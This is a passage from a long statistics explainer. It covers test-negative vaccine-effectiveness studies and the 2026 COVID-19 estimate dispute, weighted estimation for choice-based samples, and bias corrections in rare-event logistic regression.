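The group sizes and the willingness to seek care both cancel. The result equals r₁/r₀ if the vaccine does not affect the other infections, so that q₁ = q₀, and if the ratio s₁/s₀ is the same for influenza as for the other infections. The second condition is met if vaccination does not change who gets tested, given their symptoms, but it can also be met when vaccinated people are more likely to get tested, as in the example.

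The first condition can fail when the controls include patients with COVID-19. People who get influenza vaccines are more likely to get COVID-19 vaccines too. If the COVID-19 vaccines protect them, too few of the patients with COVID-19 will be vaccinated against influenza, and using these patients as controls will make the influenza vaccine look less effective than it is. Maloney and colleagues therefore excluded patients who tested positive for the COVID-19 virus.

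Doctors can violate the second assumption by choosing whom to test. *Test-Negative Design Reduces Confounding by Healthcare-Seeking Attitude in Case-Control Studies* raises this concern about Japanese studies that used records of tests ordered in routine care. Suppose vaccination makes influenza milder, so doctors test 90% of unvaccinated influenza patients but only 70% of vaccinated ones, while testing patients without influenza at the same rate whether or not they were vaccinated. A vaccine that is 50% effective would then appear to be 61% effective.

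VISION may have this problem because it uses existing medical records. The U.S. Flu VE Network, which actively enrols patients, estimated vaccine effectiveness at 24% (8% to 38%), compared with VISION's 36%. But this difference could easily be due to chance, and in children, another network with mostly active enrolment estimated 41%, slightly above VISION's 38%.

Jackson and Nelson (2013), in *The test-negative design for estimating influenza vaccine effectiveness*, concluded that researchers must adjust for calendar time and use only data from periods when influenza is circulating. For example, suppose 20% of patients have had a useless vaccine by October and 50% by January. If a study has 100 cases and 900 controls in October, and 900 of each in January, pooling the months gives an odds ratio of 1.65, and the vaccine appears harmful.

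### How testing can create an association

A causal diagram uses arrows to show which variables affect which. In a simple diagram of this design, one arrow runs from vaccination to infection and another from infection to testing, because infected people develop symptoms. Caution about health has arrows to both vaccination and testing. Testing is a collider on the path between caution and infection because both have arrows pointing to it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness*, describe how restricting a study to tested people can link the causes of testing to each other.

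Suppose a vaccine does nothing and a virus infects 10% of people. The population consists of 10,000 cautious people, 80% of them vaccinated, and 10,000 others, 40% of them vaccinated. Everyone with the virus gets tested. Among people without it, 50% of the cautious get tested, perhaps before travelling or visiting a relative, but 10% of the others do.

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Odds of vaccination |
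|---|---|---|---|
| Infected (all tested) | 1,200 | 800 | 1.5 |
| Uninfected, whole population | 10,800 | 7,200 | 1.5 |
| Uninfected and tested | 3,960 | 1,440 | 2.75 |

The odds ratio is 1 in the whole population but 1.5/2.75, or 0.55, among tested people, so the useless vaccine appears to be 45% effective. This collider bias arises because people who get tested without having the virus are mostly cautious, and cautious people are mostly vaccinated.

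If researchers could measure caution, they could analyse cautious and less cautious people separately, and the odds ratio would be 1 in both groups. They can also enrol only people with a defined set of symptoms. Suppose 10% of uninfected people in each group have another respiratory illness and all of them get tested. The controls are then 1,080 vaccinated and 720 unvaccinated people, and the odds ratio is again 1.

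In *Revisiting assumptions in test-negative studies for estimating vaccine effectiveness*, Sullivan, Khvorov and colleagues (2023) examine COVID-19 studies, some of which did not require participants to have symptoms, and recommend a clinical definition that does. Influenza studies have usually required symptoms. According to *The need for a clinical case definition in test-negative design studies*, researchers were already using the design widely for COVID-19 before they examined whether it was suitable.

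People who seek care with the required symptoms can still differ from one another. Li and colleagues give the example of healthcare workers, who are more exposed to influenza, more likely to be vaccinated and more likely to seek care. Previous infection could also affect both vaccination and the risk of illness.

### Imperfect tests and records

False test results move people between the case and control groups. In the earlier example, where the vaccine is 50% effective and 11,400 people get tested, different errors have these effects:

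| Test | Apparent effectiveness |
|---|---|
| No errors | 50% |
| Misses 20% of influenza infections | 48% |
| Wrongly positive in 5% of people without influenza | 44% |
| Misses 30% of infections in vaccinated people and 20% in others | 55% |

False positives bias the estimate more than missed infections here because uninfected patients greatly outnumber infected ones. Likewise, in the simulations of childhood influenza in *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, false positives made the vaccine look less effective, while missed infections had no effect on the estimate. The situation in the last row of the table could occur if vaccination reduces the amount of virus in the nose, making infections harder to detect.

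Zeno, Praphasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Validity of influenza vaccine effectiveness calculations using a test-negative design in Thailand*, measured how several errors affected estimates from real data. The usual estimate of vaccine effectiveness for 2023–24 was 37% (14% to 54%). Surveillance staff had missed 60 of 388 vaccinations, but correcting the records raised the estimate only to 39%. Leaving out patients whose symptoms had started more than five days earlier, when tests often miss the virus, raised it to 42%. The intervals are too wide to distinguish either change from chance.

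### A randomised check: dengue in Yogyakarta

*Wolbachia* is a bacterium that makes the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* less able to transmit dengue, and infected females pass it to their offspring. For *Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue* (2021), Utarini, Indriani and colleagues divided a 26 km² area of Yogyakarta, Indonesia, into 24 clusters. They released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia* in 12 randomly chosen clusters and left the others untreated.

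Researchers measured the result with a test-negative design. Over two years, 18 clinics enrolled people aged 3 to 45 who had had a fever for one to four days with no obvious cause, and tested their blood for dengue.

| | Treated areas | Untreated areas |
|---|---|---|
| Dengue | 67 | 318 |
| No dengue | 2,838 | 3,083 |
| Total | 2,905 | 3,401 |

The odds ratio is (67/318)/(2,838/3,083), or 0.23, which is an efficacy of 77%. Treating the patients as independent would give a confidence interval of about 70% to 82%. Utarini and colleagues report a wider one, 65% to 85%, because their trial randomised areas, and people in the same area share mosquitoes.

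Chance decided which areas received the mosquitoes, whereas people in an ordinary vaccine study choose whether to be vaccinated, and those who do may differ in ways nobody measured. In the causal diagram, randomisation removes the arrows to treatment from caution, wealth, occupation and every other characteristic. If a coin toss had decided vaccination in the collider example, half of the cautious people and half of the others would be vaccinated. The odds of vaccination would then be 1 among both cases and tested controls, however unequal the testing. With only 24 areas, chance could still produce some imbalance, so the researchers restricted the randomisation to allocations that balanced the areas' baseline characteristics.

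Treatment can change who gets tested even when it is randomised, and Li and colleagues note that selection bias is possible in a randomised test-negative trial. The releases were not secret, so residents who felt protected might have stopped going to the clinic with a fever. But patients in the first days of a fever usually do not know whether they have dengue, so such a change would probably affect cases and controls alike and cancel out. The numbers of patients without dengue were also similar in treated and untreated areas.

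It does not guarantee that treatment leaves the control illnesses unchanged, either. *Wolbachia* may also block chikungunya, another virus that these mosquitoes carry, so the researchers excluded the four patients who had it.

Andrews, Halloran and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Test-Negative Design for COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness Using Randomized Trial Data*, checked the design against five placebo-controlled vaccine trials. They analysed only the participants who had developed symptoms and taken a test, as a test-negative study would, and compared the resulting estimates of vaccine effectiveness with the trеials' own results. For Moderna's vaccine, the test-negative estimates were 92.5% to 94.0%, depending on how they selected tests, and the trial result was 93.2%. For Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in the United States, the test-negative estimate was about 71% and the trial result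 was 73%. Agreement was worse in some smaller groups, including one where the test-negative estimates were 58% to 68% and the trial result was 75%.

The check shows that the calculation works when its conditions hold. In the trials, vaccination was assigned at random and everyone was told to report symptoms and get tested, so the check can't establish that those conditions hold in ordinary use.

The first condition is in some doubt because people who received Moderna's vaccine had 15.5% fewer illnesses that tested negative for COVID-19. The vaccine may protect against some other infections, or the tests may have missed some cases of COVID-19. Protection of this size against other infections would lower an estimated effectiveness of 93% only to 92%, but one of 50% to 41%.

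### The dispute over COVID-19 estimates

Estimates near 50% became a political issue in 2026. In a study led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Wiegand and colleagues applied the design to the 2025–26 COVID-19 vaccine. The study covered 85,725 emergency or urgent care visits and 26,073 hospitalisations, according to UCHealth's *New study* (2026). The vaccine was 50% effective against these visits and 55% effective against hospitalisation. CIDRAP's *Study suggests 2025-26 COVID vaccine cuts emergency, urgent care visits by half* describes this protection as additional, since most adults already had some immunity.

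The CDC's journal had scheduled a COVID-19 vaccine study for spring, and the agency's Office of Science had cleared it. Jay Bhattacharya, the acting director, then objected to the study's method, and it appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in June, according to ABC News' *COVID-19 vaccine study that was blocked from CDC journal is published elsewhere* (2026). In March, the CDC's journal had published influenza estimates by Maloney and colleagues that use the same design. A health department official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Bhattacharya had not been in a position to review the influenza paper and would have raised the same concern about it.

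In the Washington Examiner's *CDC head Jay Bhattacharya hits back at critics*, Bhattacharya criticizes the design partly because it includes only people with symptoms, which leaves out vaccinated people who stayed well. This objection is weak because the controls only have to represent the study base. Requiring symptoms also helps prevent collider bias, but it limits the conclusion to illness that leads people to seek care, so the study cannot show how well the vaccine prevents infection.

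His concern about previous infections is more substantial, but the bias could easily make the vaccine look less effective than it is. Suppose the vaccine halves the risk and a recent infection cuts it by 70%. If 60% of unvaccinated people but only 40% of vaccinated people were recently infected, the vaccine appears to be 38% effective instead of 50%. KFF's *Estimating Effectiveness of Influenza and COVID-19 Vaccines* also warns that ignoring infection history can lead to underestimates. Defenders of the design reply that previous infection matters little now that most Americans have had the virus, but vaccinated and unvaccinated people could still differ in how recently they had it.

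Behaviour could make the vaccine look more effective than it is. For a useless vaccine to appear 50% effective, the odds of vaccination would have to be twice as high among the controls as in the population that produced the cases. The collider example came close to that difference, but only because many healthy people got tested. Such a large difference is much less plausible among patients with symptoms, though a smaller one could exaggerate a real benefit.

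At a CDC forum in June, the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff argued that these studies should not include people with different diseases, and asked why researchers had not used longer-term studies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the biostatistician Natalie Dean wrote in a commentary that the design's practicality for routine monitoring outweighs its well-understood shortcomings. A new placebo trial each year would answer most of the objections, but KFF reports that experts generally consider it unethical to withhold an approved vaccine for a trial.

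### Negative controls

A negative control outcome is one the vaccine cannot affect. If vaccinated people appear to have less of it, they probably differ from unvaccinated people in some other way. Zeno and colleagues used rhinovirus infection, a common cause of colds, and estimated the influenza vaccine's effectiveness against it as −14% (−55% to 16%). The estimate gives no sign that the vaccinated patients were generally healthier, but the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate bias.

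Even with this design, vaccinated and unvaccinated patients in the Thai data also differed in how often they sought care. Vaccinated patients had a median of eight healthcare visits in the previous year, compared with four for the unvaccinated. Adjusting for visits lowered the estimate from 37% to 32%.

Li and colleagues go further and correct the bias with two negative controls. One is a negative control exposure, which cannot affect infection, such as an earlier vaccination against another disease. The other is a negative control outcome, such as an injury. Both are related to how readily people seek care, so each measures it imperfectly.

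If researchers in the collider example knew who was cautious, they could apply the correction by weighting each case by one over the probability that an equally cautious person has the same vaccination status. Vaccinated cases would count 1/0.8, or 1.25, times if cautious and 1/0.4, or 2.5, times if not. The weighted totals are 2,000 vaccinated and 2,000 unvaccinated cases, which correctly gives a risk ratio of 1. The calculation counts only the cases, so the excess of cautious people among the controls does not distort it.

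Suppose nobody recorded caution, but 80% of cautious people and 30% of the others have had an earlier, unrelated vaccination. Researchers can give each vaccinated case a weight of 0.75 if the person had that earlier vaccination and 3.25 if not. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 3.25 = 1.25 for the cautious and 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 3.25 = 2.5 for the others, as required. The total is again 2,000. A similar pair of weights works for the unvaccinated cases.

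Researchers would not know the 80% and 30% either, so they need the negative control outcome. They choose weights that make the weighted number of vaccinated controls with an injury equal the total number of controls with an injury, and do the same for controls without an injury. They then repeat both steps for the unvaccinated controls.

Li and colleagues applied the method to COVID-19 tests at the University of Michigan, including tests of people without symptoms. Vaccination before December 2020 was associated with COVID-19 infection even after adjustment, a sign of hidden bias. The correction lowered estimated effectiveness from 95.8% to 94.0%, which raised a vaccinated person's estimated risk from 4.2% to 6.0% of an unvaccinated person's. The corrected estimate is also closer to the 94% and 95% found in the Moderna and Pfizer trials. The method assumes that infection is rare and that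 the vaccine works equally well in cautious and incautious people. It also assumes that the earlier vaccination is related to infection and testing only through the characteristics it stands in for. Researchers have to judge this last assumption from outside knowledge.

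## Commuters' travel choices: weighting the sample back to the population

In the 1970s, economists modelling how people choose to travel needed data on commuters' journeys and choices. If 10% of a city's commuters take the bus, interviewing 1,000 commuters at home will yield only about 100 bus riders. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, pointed out that it is often cheaper to question public transport users at the station and drivers at the car park. Interviewers at these places know how each person chose to travel before asking a question, whereas researchers in a test-negative study learn each patient's outcome only after enrolment.

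This is choice-based sampling, the economists' version of the case-control design, and it allows more than two outcomes. Manski and Lerman expected it to save money wherever people who make the same choice gather, as students do at schools and shoppers at shopping centres.

Sampling riders at bus stops complicates estimation because the chance that a rider has a long walk home depends on two things: how a long walk affects the choice of bus, which the researcher wants to estimate, and how many people in the city have a long walk, which the researcher may not know. Lerman and Manski (1976), in *Alternative Sampling Procedures for Calibrating Disaggregate Choice Models*, called maximum likelihood for such samples extremely complex and offered a simpler estimator that needed only minor changes to existing software.

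### The weighted estimator

Let Q be the share of the population that makes a given choice and H the share of the sample that made it. Manski and Lerman give each person the weight Q/H for the choice that person made. If bus riders are 10% of commuters and 50% of the sample, each rider's weight is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and each driver's is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The software then chooses the intercept and slopes that maximise

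Σ wᵢ log Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the choice person i made. Ordinary maximum likelihood is the same calculation with every weight equal to 1.

Take an invented sample of 500 bus riders and 500 drivers, some of whom work in the city centre:

| | Bus riders | Drivers | Share taking the bus | Weighted riders | Weighted drivers | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
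| Work in the centre | 300 | 100 | 75% | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Work elsewhere | 200 | 400 | 33% | 40 | 720 | 5% |

If the model gives people who work in the centre a 25% chance of taking the bus, each rider among them adds 0.2 × log(0.25), or −0.28, to the total, and each driver adds 1.8 × log(0.75), or −0.52. For this group, a probability of 25% gives the highest total.

The estimator works because the weights restore each group's share of the population. Riders make up half of the sample, and their weight of 0.2 reduces their share to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is their share of the city. Drivers make up the other half, and their weight of 1.8 raises their share to 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. Apart from chance, the weighted average of log P therefore matches the average from a random sample, and the same intercept and slopes maximise it. This reasoning does not depend on the logistic formula, so the weights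 also work for probit, where correcting the intercept does not correct the slopes.

The researcher has to know Q, perhaps from administrative totals. The riders interviewed must also represent all riders. If interviewers visit bus stops only in the morning rush hour, the weights will correct the number of riders, but morning rush-hour riders will still be overrepresented among them.

### Why the usual standard errors are wrong

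In the table, the odds ratio between working in the centre and taking the bus is 6, with or without weights. The variance of its logarithm is 1/300 + 1/200 + 1/100 + 1/400, which gives a standard error of 0.14. Software that treats the weighted counts as real people uses 60, 40, 180 and 720, and reports a standard error of 0.22. If the researcher multiplies every weight by 10 to match a city of 10,000 commuters, the reported standard error falls to 0.07, although the data have not changed.

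Ordinary software calculates the standard error from the curvature of the log-likelihood, or how sharply it falls on either side of its maximum. Without weights, this curvature measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. But a weight of 1.8 multiplies a driver's contribution to the curvature by 1.8 and the contribution to the variance by 1.8², or 3.24, so the curvature no longer measures that variation.

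The robust, or "sandwich", variance from the case-cohort study separately calculates the weighted curvature of the log-likelihood, A, and the sum of the squared weighted contributions to its slope, B. The variance is then B/A² for a single coefficient, and A⁻¹BA⁻¹ in matrix form for several. Multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies both B and A² by 100, so the variance stays the same, as choicer's *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, a guide to current software, notes. In the example, the robust standard error is 0.14, which is correct.

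King and Zeng tested the usual and robust standard errors on simulated datasets of 1,000 observations in which about 2.8% were events, discarding up to 90% of the non-events. With weighting, the usual standard errors became badly biased as more non-events were discarded, while the robust ones stayed close to the true variation in the estimates. With an intercept correction, both were about right.

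### Correcting only the constants

Travel models often cover more than two choices. In multinomial logit, the extension of logistic regression to several alternatives, each alternative j has a score Vⱼ, which is a constant plus slopes times characteristics such as cost and travel time. The probability of choosing it is

Pⱼ = e^(Vⱼ) / Σₖ e^(Vₖ)

Sampling by choice multiplies e^(Vⱼ) by Hⱼ/Qⱼ, which is the same as adding log(Hⱼ/Qⱼ) to the constant. McFadden therefore observed that if every alternative has its own constant, ordinary unweighted estimation gives the right slopes, and only the constants need correcting. (One alternative's constant is fixed at zero, because only differences between scores matter.)

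Suppose 10% of commuters take the bus, 20% the train and 70% a car, and a third of the sample uses each. The sampling adds 1.20 to the constant for the bus, 0.51 for the train and −0.74 for the car. If the constants are measured relative to the car, the researcher subtracts 1.95 from the bus constant and 1.25 from the train constant. With only two alternatives, this is the same as the intercept correction from the Singapore study. If the model had no constants, the slopes would have to account for the surplus of bus riders, and the model might exaggerate the appeal of low fares.

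The result does not extend to some relatives of logit, such as nested logit, which groups alternatives that share unmeasured attractions, so that a new train line might draw more people from some alternatives than from others. Each alternative's constant then appears both in its own score and in a term for its group, and the sampling shifts only the first. *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006) demonstrated the problem on a synthetic population of 507,600 Swiss travellers choosing between a train, a car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed train. Train users were 13% of the population but 60% of each sample. Across 100 samples of 5,000 people, ordinary estimation gave significantly wrong values for most of the coefficients, including slopes. An estimator that also estimates the sampling shifts recovered everything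 except the Swissmetro constant, which it could not separate from the shift.

### Estimators that use more of the information

Weighting discards information. It gives each bus rider in the example a ninth of a driver's weight, although riders are just as informative about the slopes. Manski and McFadden proposed an alternative in 1981 that models the choice given that the person is in the sample:

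Pⱼ* = (PⱼHⱼ/Qⱼ) / Σₖ(PₖHₖ/Qₖ)

Maximising the sum of log P* needs no weights, but it is not fully efficient because it does not use all the information in the population shares. If 10% of commuters take the bus, the model's probabilities of taking the bus must average 10% over all commuters in the city. Checking this requires the distribution of commuters' characteristics.

Cosslett (1981), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Choice-Based Samples*, estimated that distribution along with the coefficients and showed that the resulting estimator is efficient in large samples. But it is very difficult to compute, because each person in the sample adds another unknown. Imbens (1992), in *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*, achieved the same precision with an easier computation. Imbens first assumed that characteristics take a limited set of known values, derived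 the maximum likelihood equations, and rearranged them so that they no longer depended on the list of values. The equations remain valid when characteristics vary continuously, and they work whether the researcher knows the population shares exactly, partly or not at all.

Imbens compared the estimators on simulated samples of 200, half from each of two choices. In one probit example, where 90% of the population made the same choice, the true slope was 1.73:

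| Estimator | Average slope | Standard deviation across samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the sampling | 2.06 | 0.35 |
| Manski and Lerman's weights | 1.89 | 0.42 |
| Manski and McFadden | 1.82 | 0.29 |
| Imbens | 1.82 | 0.29 |

The weighted slope had about twice the variance of the other two corrected estimates. Weighting was nearly as precise as the alternatives when the more popular choice had a 75% share, which made the weights less unequal. Imbens's estimator improved on Manski and McFadden's mainly in the constant, whose standard deviation fell from 0.10 to 0.07 in another example.

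For logit with two choices, these refinements reduce to the intercept correction. In the bus example, H/Q is 5 for riders and 0.56 for drivers, so the odds under P* are nine times the odds under P. Maximising Manski and McFadden's likelihood is therefore the same as fitting an ordinary logistic regression and subtracting log(9), or 2.20, from the intercept. Hsieh, Manski and McFadden proved this equivalence in 1985, and King and Zeng proved that Imbens's estimator also reduces to the intercept correction if it uses the observed sample shares. A researcher who trusts the logistic model thus has little reason to use a more complicated method.

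### When the model is wrong

The usual argument for weighting is that the model may be wrong. If the log-odds follow a curve and the researcher fits a straight line, the weighted estimate still approaches the line that best fits the population, while the unweighted estimate approaches a line that depends on the ratio of cases to controls in the sample.

This argument takes for granted that the population's best-fitting line is what the researcher wants. A curve has a different slope at every point, and each method estimates the slope at some value of x. Scott (2006), in *The Analysis of Population-based Case Control Studies*, gives two examples in which one person in 400 is a case:

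| True log-odds | Slope with population weights | Slope with equal numbers, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept + 4x − 0.6x² | 1.89, the slope at x = 1.76 | 2.61, the slope at x = 1.16 |
| Intercept + 2x + 0.3x² | 3.25, the slope at x = 2.08 | 2.77, the slope at x = 1.28 |

Weighting to the population gives the slope for people at higher risk, while an unweighted fit to equal numbers of cases and controls gives a slope closer to the one at the population's average x. People with a fitted probability p influence the slope roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. When cases are rare, only people far out in the upper tail have fitted probabilities near 50%. In a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, everyone's fitted probability is higher, so people nearer the average reach 50%. Someone who wants odds ratios for high-risk people may prefer the weighted slope,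 but there is no general reason to treat it as the right one. Scott and Wild (2002), in *On the robustness of weighted methods for fitting models to case–control data*, therefore concluded that the conventional belief that weighting is more robust is not always justified.

Weighting can also make estimates much less precise. In one of Scott's two examples, with 200 cases and 200 controls, the weighted estimate was only 16% as efficient as the unweighted one, and its average was 0.24 away from the value it was meant to estimate. Even as an estimate of the population's line, it had a larger mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, than the unweighted estimate. In a large enough sample the weighted estimate would have the smaller error, because its bias and variance would shrink but the distance between the two lines would not. Limiting the ratio between the largest and smallest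 weights to 10 to 1, instead of 400 to 1, raised the efficiency to 70% and cut the small-sample bias to 0.04. The resulting slope applies to a value of x about halfway between those for the weighted and unweighted slopes.

Another compromise suits studies that select their controls through a complicated survey. In a study of meningitis in Auckland, the chance of selection within the sampled households ranged from 4% for some older children to 70% for Pacific Islander infants. Scott's method keeps the survey weights that correct for this unequal selection among the controls, but rescales them so that cases and controls count in proportion to their numbers in the sample. In simulations based on that study, the method was at least 50% more efficient than full population weights. Scott says the survey statisticians Korn and Graubard rarely saw such large gains in their own work.

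A researcher could try to avoid the dilemma by testing for curvature first. Scott chose curves that a standard test would detect only about half the time with 200 cases and 200 controls. With 800 of each, the same test would detect them more than 95% of the time, and the researcher could add the squared term. So samples large enough to favour weighting are often also large enough to reveal the curve, if the researcher tests for the right kind of error. *Robustness of semiparametric efficiency in nearly-true models for two-phase samples* (Lumley, 2017) examines model errors too small for any test to detect reliably. In the worst case, the bias they cause in the efficient estimator can be comparable to the extra variability of a weighted one, so the efficient estimator loses its advantage.

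King and Zeng recommend the intercept correction for researchers who are confident of their model. For everyone else, they recommend weighting with further corrections for rare events. Scott recommends fitting the model both ways. If the slopes are similar, the researcher can use the standard errors to choose between the two methods. If the slopes differ by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong, and a researcher who cannot improve it has to decide which people the slope should describe.

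## Wars between states: correcting logistic regression when events are few

Political scientists who study war often use data on every pair of countries in every year. King and Zeng assembled 303,814 of these yearly pairs from the period since the Second World War. Of these, 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. Many of the others, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, have so little to do with each other that war is hard to imagine. Measuring anything new for 303,814 pairs is expensive, so researchers had mostly settled for a few crude variables.

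King and Zeng proposed collecting data on all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs of states. Most peaceful pairs add little information because a pair with probability P of war contributes to the precision of the estimates in proportion to P(1 − P). A pair with a 10% chance of war contributes about 900 times as much as one with a 0.01% chance.

King and Zeng advise against collecting more than roughly two to five peaceful pairs for each war. Including the wars, the sample would then have 3,126 to 6,252 pairs, or 1% to 2% of the full dataset. A researcher can also start with equal numbers of wars and peaceful pairs, then add peaceful pairs until the confidence intervals are narrow enough. Collecting fewer pairs leaves more resources for measuring better variables, such as leaders' perceptions of each other.

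Choosing controls is much easier here than in the coffee study, because researchers can sample at random from a complete list of country pairs. The base rate is also known. Some researchers had instead saved money by studying only "politically relevant" pairs, such as neighbours and pairs that include a major power. This is reasonable, but it changes the population that the results describe.

### Two problems with different remedies

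Sampling by outcome and having few events are two easily confused sources of distortion in a logistic regression. Suppose a researcher collects all 1,042 wars and five peaceful pairs of states for each war. This sampling adds a known constant to the intercept, here log(290.6 × 0.2), or 4.06, which the researcher can subtract.

The other problem, small-sample bias, arises whenever events are few, even if the researcher has data on the whole population. It affects the slopes as well as the intercept. It is negligible in the sample of 1,042 wars, where a rough formula, explained below, gives a bias of −0.0004 in the intercept. With only 10 wars and 50 peaceful pairs, that bias would be −0.04, while the constant that the sampling adds would still be 4.06.

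### Why the intercept comes out too low

Suppose the true probability of an event is 1% and a researcher draws 1,000 observations. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half of all samples contain 5 events and the other half contain 15. The estimated probabilities are 0.5% and 1.5%, which average 1%. The estimated log-odds are −5.29 and −4.18, which average −4.74, but the true log-odds are −4.60. The log-odds fall further when the number of events drops from 10 to 5 than they rise when it goes from 10 to 15, so the intercept, which equals the log-odds in a model without predictors, is too low on average.

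In general, this bias is about half the curvature of the log-odds times the variance of the estimated probability. If π̄ is the mean probability of an event and n is the number of observations, that works out as

bias in the intercept ≈ (π̄ − 0.5) / [nπ̄(1 − π̄)]

King and Zeng derive the same expression as a rough approximation for a model with one covariate whose slope is known. If 2.8% of 1,000 observations are events, the bias is −0.472/27.2, or −0.017, which makes the estimated odds 1.7% too low. The bias is negative whenever events make up less than half of the data.

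Researchers usually have to estimate the slopes too. In King and Zeng's simulations, where the true slope was positive, the estimated slope was too high on average while the intercept was too low. The two errors partly offset each other because maximum likelihood makes the fitted probabilities add up to the observed number of events.

For the same reason, the average prediction is not too low. King and Zeng warn that logistic regression can "sharply underestimate the probability of rare events", but this can happen only for particular units or groups. In the example above, the estimated probability is unbiased even though the intercept is biased.

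### Correcting the coefficients

With several covariates, King and Zeng estimate the bias in all the coefficients at once by running one more regression. For each observation i, take its fitted probability π̂ᵢ and the squared standard error of its fitted log-odds, Qᵢ, and calculate

ξᵢ = Qᵢ(π̂ᵢ − 0.5)

The researcher then regresses ξ on the original covariates by least squares, giving each observation the weight π̂ᵢ(1 − π̂ᵢ). The coefficients from this regression estimate the biases, and the researcher subtracts them from the original coefficients. If the model has only an intercept, Qᵢ is 1/[nπ̂(1 − π̂)] for every observation, and the result is the formula in the previous section.

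The correction makes the estimates less variable as well as less biased, although reducing bias often increases variability. King and Zeng show that it multiplies the standard errors by approximately n/(n + k), where n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients. With 100 observations and five coefficients, the standard errors shrink by about 5%.

They also extended the correction to weighted regression, so researchers can use it with either method of adjusting for sampling by outcome. In the simulations they used to test standard errors, discarding non-events increased the bias in the uncorrected coefficients, but the corrected coefficients stayed close to their true values.

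### Adding uncertainty to the predictions

King and Zeng recommend a further correction for predicted probabilities. Suppose a model estimates a country pair's log-odds of war at −4, with a standard error of 0.5. Converting −4 directly gives a probability of 1.80%. But if the true log-odds are equally likely to be −4.5 or −3.5, the probability is either 1.10% or 2.93%, which average 2.01%.

Their formula approximates this average. If π̃ is the probability from the corrected coefficients and V is the squared standard error of the log-odds, the recommended estimate is

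π̃ + (0.5 − π̃)π̃(1 − π̃)V

In the example, the added term is 0.21 percentage points, which again gives 2.01%. The term is zero if the coefficients are known exactly; otherwise it moves the prediction towards 50%.

The result is a biased estimate. Suppose the true log-odds are −4 and samples give −4.5 or −3.5 equally often. Converting these estimates directly to probabilities gives 2.01% on average, already above the true 1.80%. Subtracting the term would approximately remove this bias, so adding it roughly doubles the bias.

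King and Zeng add it anyway because they want to minimise the mean squared error, not the bias alone. Take a unit with true log-odds of −1, a probability of 26.9%, and suppose that samples give log-odds of −2 or 0 equally often:

| Method | Estimate from −2 | Estimate from 0 | Average | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct conversion | 11.9% | 50.0% | 31.0% | 19.5 points |
| Term added | 15.9% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 18.1 points |
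| Term subtracted | 7.9% | 50.0% | 29.0% | 21.1 points |

Adding the term raises the average further above the truth but brings the two estimates closer together, and in this example the smaller variance matters more than the added bias.

Adding the term can make estimates less accurate for units at low risk. In the earlier example, where the true probability is 1.80%, it increases the root mean squared error from 0.94 to 1.11 percentage points. King and Zeng's own simulation is consistent with this. The three methods performed about equally well at low values of the covariate, and the recommended one was clearly better at high values, where the event was more likely.

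Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2017), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, found much less favourable results. They simulated 45 scenarios with ten covariates, 500 to 3,000 observations and event rates from 1% to 10%. King and Zeng's recommended probabilities had the largest bias and the largest root mean squared error in almost every scenario. In the worst case, the average prediction was 39% above the observed event rate. Puhr and colleagues averaged the errors over everyone in each dataset, and most of these people were at low risk, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A researcher who needs a good forecast for a few high-risk units might still prefer the recommended estimate, but it is a poor choice for estimating the total number of events.

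### The number of events matters, not their rarity

To see when their corrections matter, King and Zeng simulated data with one normally distributed covariate and a slope of 1. They calculated the relative risk between units one standard deviation above and below the mean, once with ordinary logistic regression and once with both corrections. The table sorts their results by the expected number of events:

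| Share of events | Observations | Expected events | Difference in relative risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 500 | 6 | 332 |
| 1.1% | 1,000 | 11 | 173 |
| 2.8% | 500 | 14 | 128 |
| 1.1% | 2,000 | 22 | 78 |
| 2.8% | 1,000 | 28 | 63 |
| 0.15% | 20,000 | 30 | 54 |
| 2.8% | 2,000 | 56 | 28 |

These differences sound larger than they are. King and Zeng illustrate the figure of 128 with a treatment that raises risk by 10% according to ordinary regression and by 128% according to their method. But the true relative risk in that simulation is about 7.1, and 128 percentage points is 1.28 in relative risk, or 18% of the true value. The simulation doesn't show that a weak effect would change by close to 128 points.

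King and Zeng conclude from the row with 20,000 observations that no sample is large enough to avoid the problem if events are rare enough. That is correct, but this sample contains only about 30 events, and its difference is similar to that in a sample of 1,000 with 28 events. Doubling the number of events roughly halves the difference, whatever their share of the data.

In a widely read blog post, *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, the sociologist Paul Allison (2012) argues that the number of events matters more than their share of the data. He considers 20 events among 1,000 observations a problem, but says 200 among 10,000 may be enough and 2,000 among 100,000 are plenty, although events make up 2% of the data each time. With 20 events among 100,000 observations, the bias may still be substantial.

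When events are rare, the formula for the bias in the estimated intercept gives a value close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. For 20 events, it gives −0.024 with 1,000 observations and −0.025 with 100,000, so the 99,000 additional non-events make almost no difference.

Models with more covariates need more events, and Allison mentions a common rule of thumb of at least ten events for each coefficient. No correction can make up for having almost no data. Allison told a reader with two events among 214 people that sometimes you have to give up.

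### Firth's penalised likelihood

Allison recommends a method that the statistician David Firth published in 1993. King and Zeng estimate the bias and then subtract it, whereas Firth changes the likelihood so that its maximum is less biased from the start. The software maximises

log L(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

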